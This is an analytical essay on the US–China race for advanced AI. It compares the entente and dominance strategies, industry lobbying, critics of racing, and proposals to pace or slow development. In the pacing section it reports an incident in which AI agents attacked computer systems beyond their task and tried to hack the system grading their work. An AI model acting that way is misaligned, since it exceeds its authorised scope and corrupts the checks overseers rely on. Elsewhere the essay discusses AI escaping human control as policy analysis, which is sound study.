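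A better argument than these slogans is that a country may never regain a lost lead in AI. A country that falls behind in shipbuilding or cars can usually invest and catch up, but that may not be possible in AI if AI can improve itself rapidly. Segal's warning to middle powers about this would apply equally to the United States if China were the leader.

A lost lead could also be hard to recover for commercial reasons, even without self-improving AI. Chhabra compares AI to 5G mobile networks. He says America and its allies supplied the parts Chinese companies lacked until those companies were strong enough to compete worldwide, and then subsidies and coercion crowded out Western suppliers. A government whose hospitals and ministries depend on one country's AI has strong reasons not to switch.

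If either account is right, racing unnecessarily would do less lasting harm than failing to race when the race was real. The United States could later correct overspending and restore useful rules it had dropped, but it might never recover from falling behind. The argument is serious and does not require certainty about AGI, but it assumes that racing carries no comparable risk of permanent harm, which critics dispute. Officials rarely address this objection, apart from saying that victory will make the risks easier to manage.

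### How the policy differs from the entente strategy

The entente strategy gives the lead to a coalition, while the dominance policy gives it to the United States. American officials still need allies. The first Trump administration pressed the Netherlands to keep ASML's best machines out of China, and the Biden administration coordinated wider equipment controls with other governments. But in the export programme, allies are mainly customers. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned Europeans against partnering with authoritarian regimes and against "excessive regulation of the AI sector". Neither Vance nor the Action Plan's opening promise of dominance offers allies an equal share of control.

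Officials have also said little about terms for China. The closest they came in the 2026 statements to Aschenbrenner's offer of shared benefits is Bessent's plan to adopt "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and "roll those out to the world". He has also written that the danger to AI safety is that another country will set the world's standard. He makes clear that the United States would write the rules, but not what China would get for following them.

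The entente strategy and Trump's position differ most on safety. Proponents of the strategy argue that a long lead would let democracies slow down at a dangerous moment. When Trump was asked directly about slowing down while America was ahead, he treated the lead as a reason to keep going. In his view, America should protect its lead, and at no stage would it use that lead to slow down.

The policy is simpler to carry out than the entente strategy because it needs no agreement among allies and no plan for what follows victory. It is also less reassuring to a rival. A Chinese official reading Amodei would at least find an offer, however vague, while the Action Plan's first line states only the aim of winning.

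### Who promoted the race, and who gained

Many people who warn about China have made money from the policies they recommend. In an early case from Transformer's investigation, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. His notes for the hearing also included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

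The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI used the same argument, pressing for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. The Pentagon's AI budget request grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion in this period, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million in 2022. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing his essays. It mainly invests in energy companies, chips and data centres, and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

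In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 a congressional commission recommended an AGI Manhattan Project for the United States. In its 2025 advice on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

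Companies have also cited competition with China to oppose safety laws. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers test powerful models before release. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a political fund, partly to oppose policies that they say would help China gain superiority. The fund has raised over $100 million.

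The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* adds that the race brings American AI companies support from their own government, and possibly from many other governments that want a chance to compete. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that a similar motive lay behind the turn to exports, because American technology companies had reached the limit of what they could earn under hardware controls and were looking abroad.

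Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, concludes that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance has been constructed and promoted almost entirely by "US-associated actors". He thinks the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. His work and Transformer's article are not independent, because he co-wrote the paper behind the article with the article's author, Transformer's editor and Coleman Snell.

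Companies and officials can reply that having an interest in a claim does not make it false. Transformer accepts that some advocates have sincere and legitimate concerns, and the facts about Chinese power stations and chips do not depend on who cites them. Financial interests also conflict. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, Anthropic wants to stop such sales, and each says its approach is how America wins. Anthropic has also refused business from majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, which presumably costs it some revenue, although chip controls hurt its Chinese competitors.

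The same caution applies to critics. Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two research institutes that influenced Biden's chip policy. It published a story unflattering to its funder's grantees, and readers can judge that story on its evidence.

The lobbying record shows that companies found the race useful, but not that the race led to the contracts and vetoes of regulation they wanted, some of which they might have obtained anyway. The record is a reason to give less weight to unsupported assertions, such as Altman's in 2017, and to look at evidence about what China is doing.

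### Deregulation on both sides

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines how talk of a race affects safety rules, setting aside whether the race is real. He describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up oversight to gain speed and plan to "win first, tidy up later". Each country then cites the other's progress as a reason to relax its own rules, and both end up more exposed to cyberattacks, engineered diseases and AI that nobody can control.

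For this bargain to make sense, the extra speed has to produce a lasting lead, regulation has to slow companies down considerably, and the lead has to improve security by more than the missing safeguards reduce it. Abiri argues that none of these conditions holds. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. He also argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create carmakers such as Tesla and BYD.

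The performance figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a small difference in test scores can reflect many months of work, and Anthropic still put the American lead at several months or more in May 2026. A supporter of the race could also argue that delay is most dangerous for a country only slightly ahead. The comparison with cars is weak too, because carmakers had years to adapt to new standards, while AI companies measure their lead in months. Abiri's argument about shared danger is stronger. If a Chinese laboratory can soon match an American model, skipping safeguards gains the United States little time and leaves it without them after the lead is gone.

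Plenty of American evidence supports his account. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. OpenAI and Google asked the federal government for relief from state laws, and both appealed to national security. Even Anthropic, which supports some regulation, asked officials to find and remove barriers to rapid deployment.

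Abiri acknowledges that he has less evidence about China, because Beijing does not publish its internal debates. His best example is China's July 2023 regulation of generative AI. The final version dropped the draft's general licensing requirement and unrealistic demand for accuracy, but kept security assessments, the registration of algorithms and strict political controls on content. The legal scholar Angela Zhang thinks this leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage. The change came after the American chip controls but two years before the Action Plan, so it cannot be a response to the plan. It may also have had more to do with China's economy than with the United States.

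Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant at one of the meetings said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it is a direct report of an effect in China, and it concerns the announcement of the aim rather than the chip controls.

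## The case against racing for a decisive lead

Abiri objects that racing strips away safety rules in both countries. Other critics argue that a decisive lead would itself be worth less than it looks, or that nobody would be able to benefit from it. Most of them accept that superintelligence would be enormously powerful and think this is the reason not to race for it.

### A race with no human winner

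Amodei proposed the entente strategy in October 2024, and Tegmark replied the same month in *The Hopium Wars*. He distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from what he calls a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either finishes. He thinks a race to AGI is a suicide race because companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

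Much alignment work, which aims to give AI the goals its makers intend, has trained models not to say harmful things. Tegmark compared this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views, which would not change them. He also expected the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other software, and he thought research on controlling such combinations had barely begun. A coalition that scaled up quickly, as Amodei proposed, would therefore very probably reach AGI before anyone could control it. China would almost certainly race too, and both sides would cut corners.

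If Tegmark is right about control, it matters very little which country is ahead, because an American system that nobody controlled would be as dangerous to Washington as a Chinese one. In November 2024, Tegmark made the same charge against the congressional commission's plan for a government AGI programme in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (Tegmark, 2024).

Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree that AI could escape human control, but they expect to prevent it. Tegmark challenges anyone who expects to keep control to publish a plan. He says companies that claim to have a secret plan are lying, because they would want their competitors to know how to control AGI if they lost the race. But a company might keep a real plan secret because it expects to win, or because the plan would reveal how to build more capable models. The demand for a plan is still fair, since everyone else would share the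 risk.

One reader of the essay replied that the real disagreement is whether losing control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives an example of how a government might weigh the two. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which would lead either to a loss of control or to Chinese dominance. A government that thinks these outcomes are equally bad will go ahead, because it sees a 10 percent chance of disaster if it builds and a 20 percent chance if it holds back.

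Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but their example is the best reply to Tegmark, because it justifies going ahead even for a government that takes his fears seriously. That conclusion depends on the example's numbers, however. If an agreement reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to 5 percent, holding back would be safer. Holding back would also be better if officials thought human extinction more than twice as bad as Chinese dominance, assuming China would keep control of what it built.

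### Controllable tools, and what to do if China refuses

Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. He includes AI that helps to discover medicines, drive cars or develop better energy technology, as well as today's military AI. Governments would license these tools much as they license medicines and aircraft, with stricter rules for more dangerous products. Developers would have to prove safety with numbers. Tegmark gives the example of jet engines, which must have a failure rate below 0.0001 percent per hour. AGI would stay on hold until somebody could offer a comparable guarantee, and companies would have a strong financial motive to find one. He thinks a wait of another couple of decades would be worth it.

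Under the plan, countries would start with domestic safety standards rather than a treaty. Each would adopt them for its own benefit, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. The United States and China could then bring their rules into line and press other countries to follow.

In the comments under *The Hopium Wars*, a reader asked what the United States should do if it became clear that China's leaders wanted AGI as quickly as possible. The reader saw only two options, either trying to get there first, as the entente strategy proposes, or giving up and hoping that China changed course. Tegmark answered that neither country needs an agreement in order to abstain. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party no more wants to lose power to a machine than the American government does, so each would stop its own companies once it understood the danger. He said neither had done so because of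 a well-funded disinformation campaign.

This explains what China's leaders would do if they agreed with Tegmark, but the reader had asked about leaders who did not. A government that trusted its engineers would carry on, and tool AI offers the United States no remedy for that. Rendall and colleagues offer a partial one. No country wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment research could similarly make a Chinese project less likely to escape control, but it would not prevent Chinese dominance if the project succeeded.

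Other commenters objected to tool AI itself. One pointed out that a tool can help somebody build an AI that is not a tool, and Tegmark agreed that safety standards would have to ban assistants with no restrictions at all. Another complained that his definition covers any AI that people can control, including one that acts independently, and that the plan therefore amounts to saying that companies should build AI safely. These objections have become stronger since 2024. If AI already does much of the work of building its successors, as Amodei said in September 2026, regulators who permit tools and forbid AGI need a way to tell when a tool is becoming AGI.

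### How the case for racing defeats itself

The case for racing depends on assuming that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman adopt both assumptions without defending them, and argue that anyone who accepts them should be afraid to race.

For the advantage to be decisive, they argue, superintelligence has to bring a sudden leap in military power and has to defeat nuclear deterrence. A rival that expected this would regard the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States could avoid this danger:

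- China might not realise what is at stake, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- The United States might hide its progress, but a rival could learn a great deal from its data centres, energy use and supply chains.
- China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

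If Chinese spies can steal the research, China keeps up and the lead disappears, but if they cannot, China has a stronger reason to attack.

A defender of racing can reply that governments don't behave like this. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity, and they think officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But a defender who relies on Chinese leaders not believing in superintelligence cannot also argue that America must hurry because those leaders are determined to build it.

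Katzke and Futerman are too quick to dismiss the case in which China has not yet realised what is at stake. Getting a head start on a rival that is likely to realise this later would be a coherent reason for the United States to race, but it would have to keep quiet about that reason.

If the assumption of a decisive advantage is true, a loss of control is also more serious. An AI that can defeat the world's armies can defeat the country that built it if it escapes control. Loss of control becomes more likely too, because a sudden leap in capability leaves very little time to adapt safety methods designed for weaker systems. Katzke and Futerman argue that the risk is larger if the assumption is true, but take no position on how large it is.

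The obvious objection is that a country could pull ahead gradually. Critics of racing answer that its rivals would then see defeat coming and have time to spy or attack, and that gradual advances tend to spread across borders. Amodei would disagree with the last point, since he expects export controls to keep advanced chips from spreading even if ideas do. Whether a country can reach dominance slowly, and therefore more safely, depends largely on how well those controls work.

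Their argument is only against racing to superintelligence. They say that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without such a race, so the argument doesn't apply to selling American chips and software around the world, which is what some officials mean by winning.

### What racing does to safety work

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask in *Against racing to AGI* whether racing serves a country's own interests, leaving aside whether it is good for the world. They count a country as racing if it makes decisions about frontier AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. For much of the paper, they grant that AGI is feasible soon and would give its owner a decisive lead.

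They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe. An AI with unintended goals could take over, or the people who control an obedient one could use it to dominate everybody else. A rival could start a war to prevent that. Rapid change could cause a series of smaller disruptions that together lead to a collapse, and competition could lead people to gradually hand over power to AI. Solving alignment removes only the first danger. Preventing the others requires laws, institutions and agreements between governments, which take time to establish however clever AI becomes.

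Racing also weakens technical safety work. The paper borrows a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which compares the most capable AI that a developer can handle safely with the most capable one it has built. Development is safe as long as the first exceeds the second. Researchers spend much of their effort on tests that would warn them when development is about to become unsafe, but a warning is of little use to a developer that cannot stop, which is often the case in a close race.

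Defenders of racing reply that safety research needs advanced AI, both to study and to do skilled work. If so, slowing AI down would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that researchers need time with each generation of AI. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers get half as much time with each generation before a more dangerous one replaces it. This is a good answer if everything else stays equal, as they specify. A racing country could spend far more on safety than it otherwise would, though competitors usually have strong reasons to spend the money on getting ahead.

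They also doubt that winning would bring the expected reward. They doubt that a small lead would be decisive, and they argue that even a distant rival may be able to catch up by stealing a model. A widely used scale rates security at AI companies from one to five, with five meaning that a company can resist the most determined attacks by a well-resourced state. Most companies are thought to be at two or three. A rapid intelligence explosion could open a wider gap, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control, in which case no country would hold the lead.

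The most important objection is that a rival may race whatever the United States does. In that case most of the risks will exist anyway, and staying out would merely make a Chinese victory more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will. They consider such certainty unrealistic and argue that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), to which Dung also contributed, similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

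### The race America might lose

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also argue, in their October 2026 paper, that the United States could start a race and lose it. A government can choose whether to race but not whether it wins, so the choice is not between a world led by democracies and one led by China, as advocates often present it. Racing could lead to either. If an American effort spurred China into a race and then failed, it would bring about the Chinese lead it was meant to prevent.

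Rendall and colleagues also question Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead to make AI safe. The plan requires a government that wants to do this, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned. It is also unclear how Washington would get China to accept its safety rules. It would first have to reach superintelligence without provoking a war, then intimidate Beijing or overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses.

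Some of the evidence that Rendall and colleagues cite also supports the other side. They point to a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. When many developers each judge what is safe, the least cautious may decide for everybody. That is a reason to fear a race, but also to believe that somebody will build AGI whatever the United States and China agree. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement between the two governments might therefore delay superintelligence without preventing it.

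### Racing quietly and racing in public

Most of these arguments apply equally to a secret race. Declaring an aim doesn't make AI harder to control, shorten the time for safety research or make a model easier to steal. Tegmark's main argument would be the same if Amodei had never published his essay.

The claims about provocation, by contrast, depend on what a rival sees or hears. Some concern public statements. Katzke and Futerman say that advocates have given China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security, citing Amodei's phrases "robust military superiority" and "eternal 1991". Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could goad Beijing into one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum focus more on conduct, arguing that a country that races may convince its opponents that they must race too. Tegmark also says that pursuing the strategy would bring China into the race, whether or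 not anybody announces it.

A government that raced in secret to avoid alarming China would answer only the objection to announcing the strategy. It would also give its own citizens less chance to control what it was building, because a secret project escapes public debate and most oversight by legislators.

### Could democracies be trusted with it?

Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, as long as America remains a liberal democracy, but they doubt it would remain one. If superintelligence gives a country a decisive advantage over other countries, it gives the people who control the technology a similar advantage over their fellow citizens. Control might rest with one company, the head of a government project or part of the security establishment, and a coup would become far easier.

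Aschenbrenner's argument about dictators also applies to America, since a would-be dictator in Washington who controlled superintelligence would not need soldiers or police either. Katzke and Futerman suggest that superintelligence would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. Somebody would have to decide what those principles were, and a hurried, secret project would be a poor place to do it. Katzke and Futerman also consider the possibility that no democratic institution could restrain such a power, in which case the best remaining hope would be a benevolent despot.

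Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that an American monopoly could empower "internal dictators". A supporter of the entente strategy can reply that any country that builds superintelligence faces this danger, and that China already has one-party rule. That reply gives a good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but a weaker reason to want a monopoly. The danger also depends on how America organises its lead, because several competing companies would make it harder for one person to take control than a single national project would.

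*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* finds it strange that Amodei cites Chinese repression to justify helping the American government develop weapons, since he concedes that the Chinese people are its most likely victims. The criticism has some force, because American drones would not free them. But Amodei also fears that a country with a large enough advantage in AI could conquer others, which would endanger people outside China.

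Allies would also face an overwhelmingly powerful America, and the entente strategy gives them very little say in how America would use its power. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a later 2026 essay by Amodei, gives the fullest description of the coalition. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, coordinate safety rules and defend one another, while each kept full authority over its own affairs. That protects members from interference, but it also leaves Washington free to use American AI as it likes, and Amodei proposes no vote or veto for the other members.

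Allies have some leverage because they could threaten to withhold the chips and chipmaking machines that America buys from them. The threat would work best before the lead became decisive, because America could keep using the chips it already had, and superintelligence might help it replace its suppliers. Allies that want a say would be wise to ask for it early.

### Amodei's limits and who would enforce them

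In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can attack it. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes that he is stricter about what governments do at home than what they do to autocracies abroad.

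His later essay turns the principle into proposals for law:

- Autonomous weapons would have to answer to courts, legislation and senior human commanders. A court or legal panel might hold an off switch.
- The government could not use fully autonomous weapons inside the country, and the ban would ideally cover the police.
- Officials could no longer get round privacy protections by buying Americans' data from private companies and analysing it in bulk.
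- Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have access to AI at least as capable as the government's own.

These proposals address the danger of a coup. A weapon that obeys court orders could provide some of the protection that comes from soldiers refusing illegal orders. But they are only proposals, and Amodei writes that under current law the government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution. AI could then transcribe the recordings and work out what most citizens think and how loyal they are. He would support new legislation or even a constitutional amendment to prevent such abuses.

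Courts and legislatures rely on officials to carry out their decisions, and AI could let a leader do without many of them. An off switch held by a court would help only if the executive could not disable it. Amodei recognises that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies, and he wants branches of government other than the executive to provide oversight.

Companies are a weak check as well. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and that its partner Palantir also supplies the agency that tracks down migrants for deportation. It concludes that Anthropic's products could help strengthen autocracy at home. Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon shows that a company can refuse, but it may suffer heavily for doing so, and the government can look for a more obliging supplier. Amodei himself argues that neither governments nor companies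 can safely be trusted with full control of such AI.

The coalition's rules would mainly restrain its weaker members. Every member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei proposes for the United States. The coalition could enforce these rules against a small country by cutting off its chips, but it could hardly expel the United States, which would supply much of the AI that made membership attractive.

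Supporters can fairly reply that all this is a reason to pass the laws, not to let China lead. But the laws would have to be in place before the lead became decisive, and racing shortens the time available. Amodei writes that AI could become a "country of geniuses" in the years that Congress can take to act. His limits are sensible, but for now they depend mostly on the goodwill of the people they are supposed to restrain.

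### Which premises the critics deny

The table applies the critics' arguments to the five premises of the entente strategy.

| Premise | *The Hopium Wars* | Katzke and Futerman | *Against racing to AGI* | Rendall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Very advanced AI will be decisive for the state that has it | Denies: no state would control it | Accept for the sake of argument | Doubts | Leave open |
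| 2. Somebody will build it, whatever democracies decide | Denies | Deny | Denies that a rival is certain to race | Deny for now, but expect it to spread eventually |
| 3. A dictatorship in the lead would be worse | Sets aside | Accept only if democracy survives winning | Accepts that a rival's lead would be a grave threat | Accept the fear, but warn of dictators at home |
| 4. Democracies can gain and hold a large lead | Does not address | Doubt | Doubts | Doubt |
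| 5. A large lead makes safety and bargaining easier | Denies | Deny | Denies | Deny |

The critics agree most about premise 5. They all think that pursuing a lead would use up the time and trust that the lead is supposed to provide. Their objections to premise 2 depend more on how China would respond. If China were certain to race whatever the United States did, most of the critics would have a much weaker case. Tegmark's case would still hold, because the United States gains nothing by building AGI first if nobody can control it.

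## Plans to keep a lead while offering to slow down or deter

Several plans treat China as a rival but reject an unlimited race. Amodei now wants American companies to slow down, as long as they stay ahead. Other writers would trade America's power to hold back Chinese AI for a slowdown by both countries, or rely on each country's ability to wreck the other's most dangerous projects.

### What changed Amodei's mind

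In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed the kind of slowdown he had called untenable in January 2026. He calls this pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. He proposed it partly because AI had been improving much faster since the summer.

The other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to do. Some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the system that graded its work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He says milder incidents have happened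 across the industry, including at Anthropic.

He also thinks developers could now use extra time well. When people called for a pause in 2023, models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Tegmark made a similar case for delay in 2024 but was willing to wait decades.

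### The three steps

First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the same kind of access as its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Bank supervision is a precedent, as supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors and had begun working with evaluators by November.

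Second, frontier companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. Amodei acknowledges that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Leicht points out that companies have not agreed on what they would limit, which could be their models' abilities, their use of compute, or the resources they put into new systems. He thinks almost as much risk would remain if even one major developer stayed out. President Trump had also shown no interest in pacing, and some people argue that he could use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating.

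Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The day after his essay appeared, Amodei told CBS News that everyone should eventually agree on a speed limit, according to *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). He thought they should try, but the military advantage of getting ahead is so large that he did not know whether an agreement was possible. He was more confident about a narrower treaty against using AI to make biological weapons, Shultz (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*.

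A joint slowdown would need ways to verify compliance, and Singer describes the science of verification as nascent. The evaluators in the first step solve only part of this problem. An evaluator inside Anthropic can tell Americans what the company is doing, but Beijing would have little reason to believe the report. For the same reason, Chinese laboratories would have to admit people Washington trusted.

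### A slowdown no longer than the lead

In a passage that Shultz quotes, Amodei says that any slowdown by American companies should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead. He wants any agreement with China to have strict verification and, at least in the near term, to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies. He also repeats Anthropic's calls for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, and wants AI companies to strengthen their security.

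Amodei gives two reasons for fearing a Chinese lead. Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, says Amodei contradicts himself by warning of AI escaping human control but assuming, when he turns to China, that it will obey governments. This is not quite fair, because Amodei's two reasons cover both possibilities. Shultz makes the better objection that American companies are not carefully preventing these risks. Amodei's own essay describes the swarm and the incidents at other companies.

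Bauschard also asks what a lead in AI would consist of. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and trained engineers, and drones depend on all of these. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. Amodei's plan requires a way to measure the lead, because it would limit any slowdown to the lead's size.

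Export controls could help America slow down without losing its lead. Suppose America is six months ahead and China continues at full speed. If American companies drop to half speed, China catches up after a year, and they will have gained six months for safety work. But if controls also hold China to half speed, the lead does not shrink, and American companies could keep to the slower pace indefinitely. Amodei has listed chip controls and limits on distillation among the ways to slow AI worldwide, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026).

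A lead would also provide some insurance under a joint agreement. If China cheated, a country a year ahead would have time to notice and respond, whereas one that was level might already have lost. So the United States can widen its lead and slow down without contradiction, as long as it is acting alone.

Amodei's AI slowdown plan runs into trouble when it calls for China to join. A deal that slowed both countries equally would preserve the American lead, so the larger that lead, the worse the deal is for China. Chinese commentators noticed this immediately. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, complained that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead over it (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

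The United States could avoid this problem if it did not need China's agreement. *America First* asks whether the United States could pace AI alone, since no other country can produce a frontier model. If Chinese laboratories progress partly by distilling American models, as Anthropic alleges, an American slowdown would slow them too. But Amodei wants an extra year or two, which is longer than the lead of at least several months that Anthropic estimated in May. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would roughly cover the extra time, but Amodei thinks a swarm could become catastrophic during 2027. By his estimates, the United States would probably need China's cooperation before it had the lead he wants.

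### What a short lead can pay for

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* concentrates on laws the United States could pass by itself. Amodei would require companies to assess the risks of new models, submit them to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block a model's release, and even its training or use inside the company, if the model posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei still wants coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and he welcomes a hotline the two governments have set up for reporting AI incidents.

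His most specific idea is a waiting period. A company that built a much more capable model could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without human involvement or understanding.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates what this would achieve, using a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works. In this model, a wait of 60 to 90 days on every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively,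 if it continued. The company is also putting off one large training run by six weeks, but other research will continue meanwhile, and the estimated delay to dangerous capabilities is only two or three days.

These are middle estimates from very wide ranges, but they indicate the scale. A lead of several months could allow a delay of two to five months, but not the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary to make the risk very small. He therefore expects that the United States will need an international agreement. He proposes that it pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

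A pause would be a more convincing signal than an essay because America would give up part of its lead. For the same reason, it would leave America worse off if China ignored it. Amodei disagrees with Lifland about which should come first, an American pause or China's agreement. In Part 2 he calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", adding that authoritarian states must not build it first. A week later he said he would support a verifiable pause that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). He still doubted that such an agreement would last. The change is smaller than it sounds, because he would have America stop only after China agrees.

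The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, began more modestly. Before the two governments met in September, it urged them to share their worries about losing control of AI and to start discussing how to moderate the pace of its development. It did not expect a treaty. Such talks would leave each side's position intact but would not slow AI development.

### Trading throttling for pacing

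Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing*, argue that China will not sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They say the United States should therefore be prepared to threaten to throttle Chinese AI, and use that threat to get a deal that binds both countries. The United States would hold back Chinese AI only until it had a deal, and would then give up the power to do so in return for restraint. Chip controls are the obvious means of throttling.

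The difference from Amodei's plan is clearest in China's incentives to sign. If the controls stay in place whatever China does, signing would slow its AI down without getting it more chips. Its only gain would be a lower chance that an AI, perhaps an American one, escapes control. That could be enough for a government that feared losing control of AI more than falling behind. Singer thinks Beijing may stop rejecting pacing as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. But if the controls depend on China's answer, it also stands to gain by signing and lose by refusing, even if its leaders care very little about AI safety.

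The United States would have to give up something valuable, however. O'Keefe's warning about members who leave and keep the benefits also applies here, since China could keep the chips after abandoning the deal. Washington could preserve some leverage by releasing them in instalments as China proved its restraint. Anyone who finds an even contest with a dictatorship intolerable in itself will also reject the trade. Anthropic, for one, wrote in May that America's task was largely "to avoid squandering our advantage".

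The threat to withhold chips also has to be believable. Officials defended the H200 sales on commercial grounds, not as a concession in exchange for limits on Chinese AI. A government that sells chips for commercial reasons has less to offer in safety negotiations, and its threat to stop selling them is less believable.

American diplomats could instead make the threat in private, telling Beijing what would lead the United States to tighten or lift its controls. China would still face the pressure, but its leaders could accept the terms without seeming to give in to a public ultimatum.

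### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, which relies on threats from both sides. Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Wang had placed the "AI War" advertisement, but their paper argues that an open American bid for superintelligence would be extremely dangerous.

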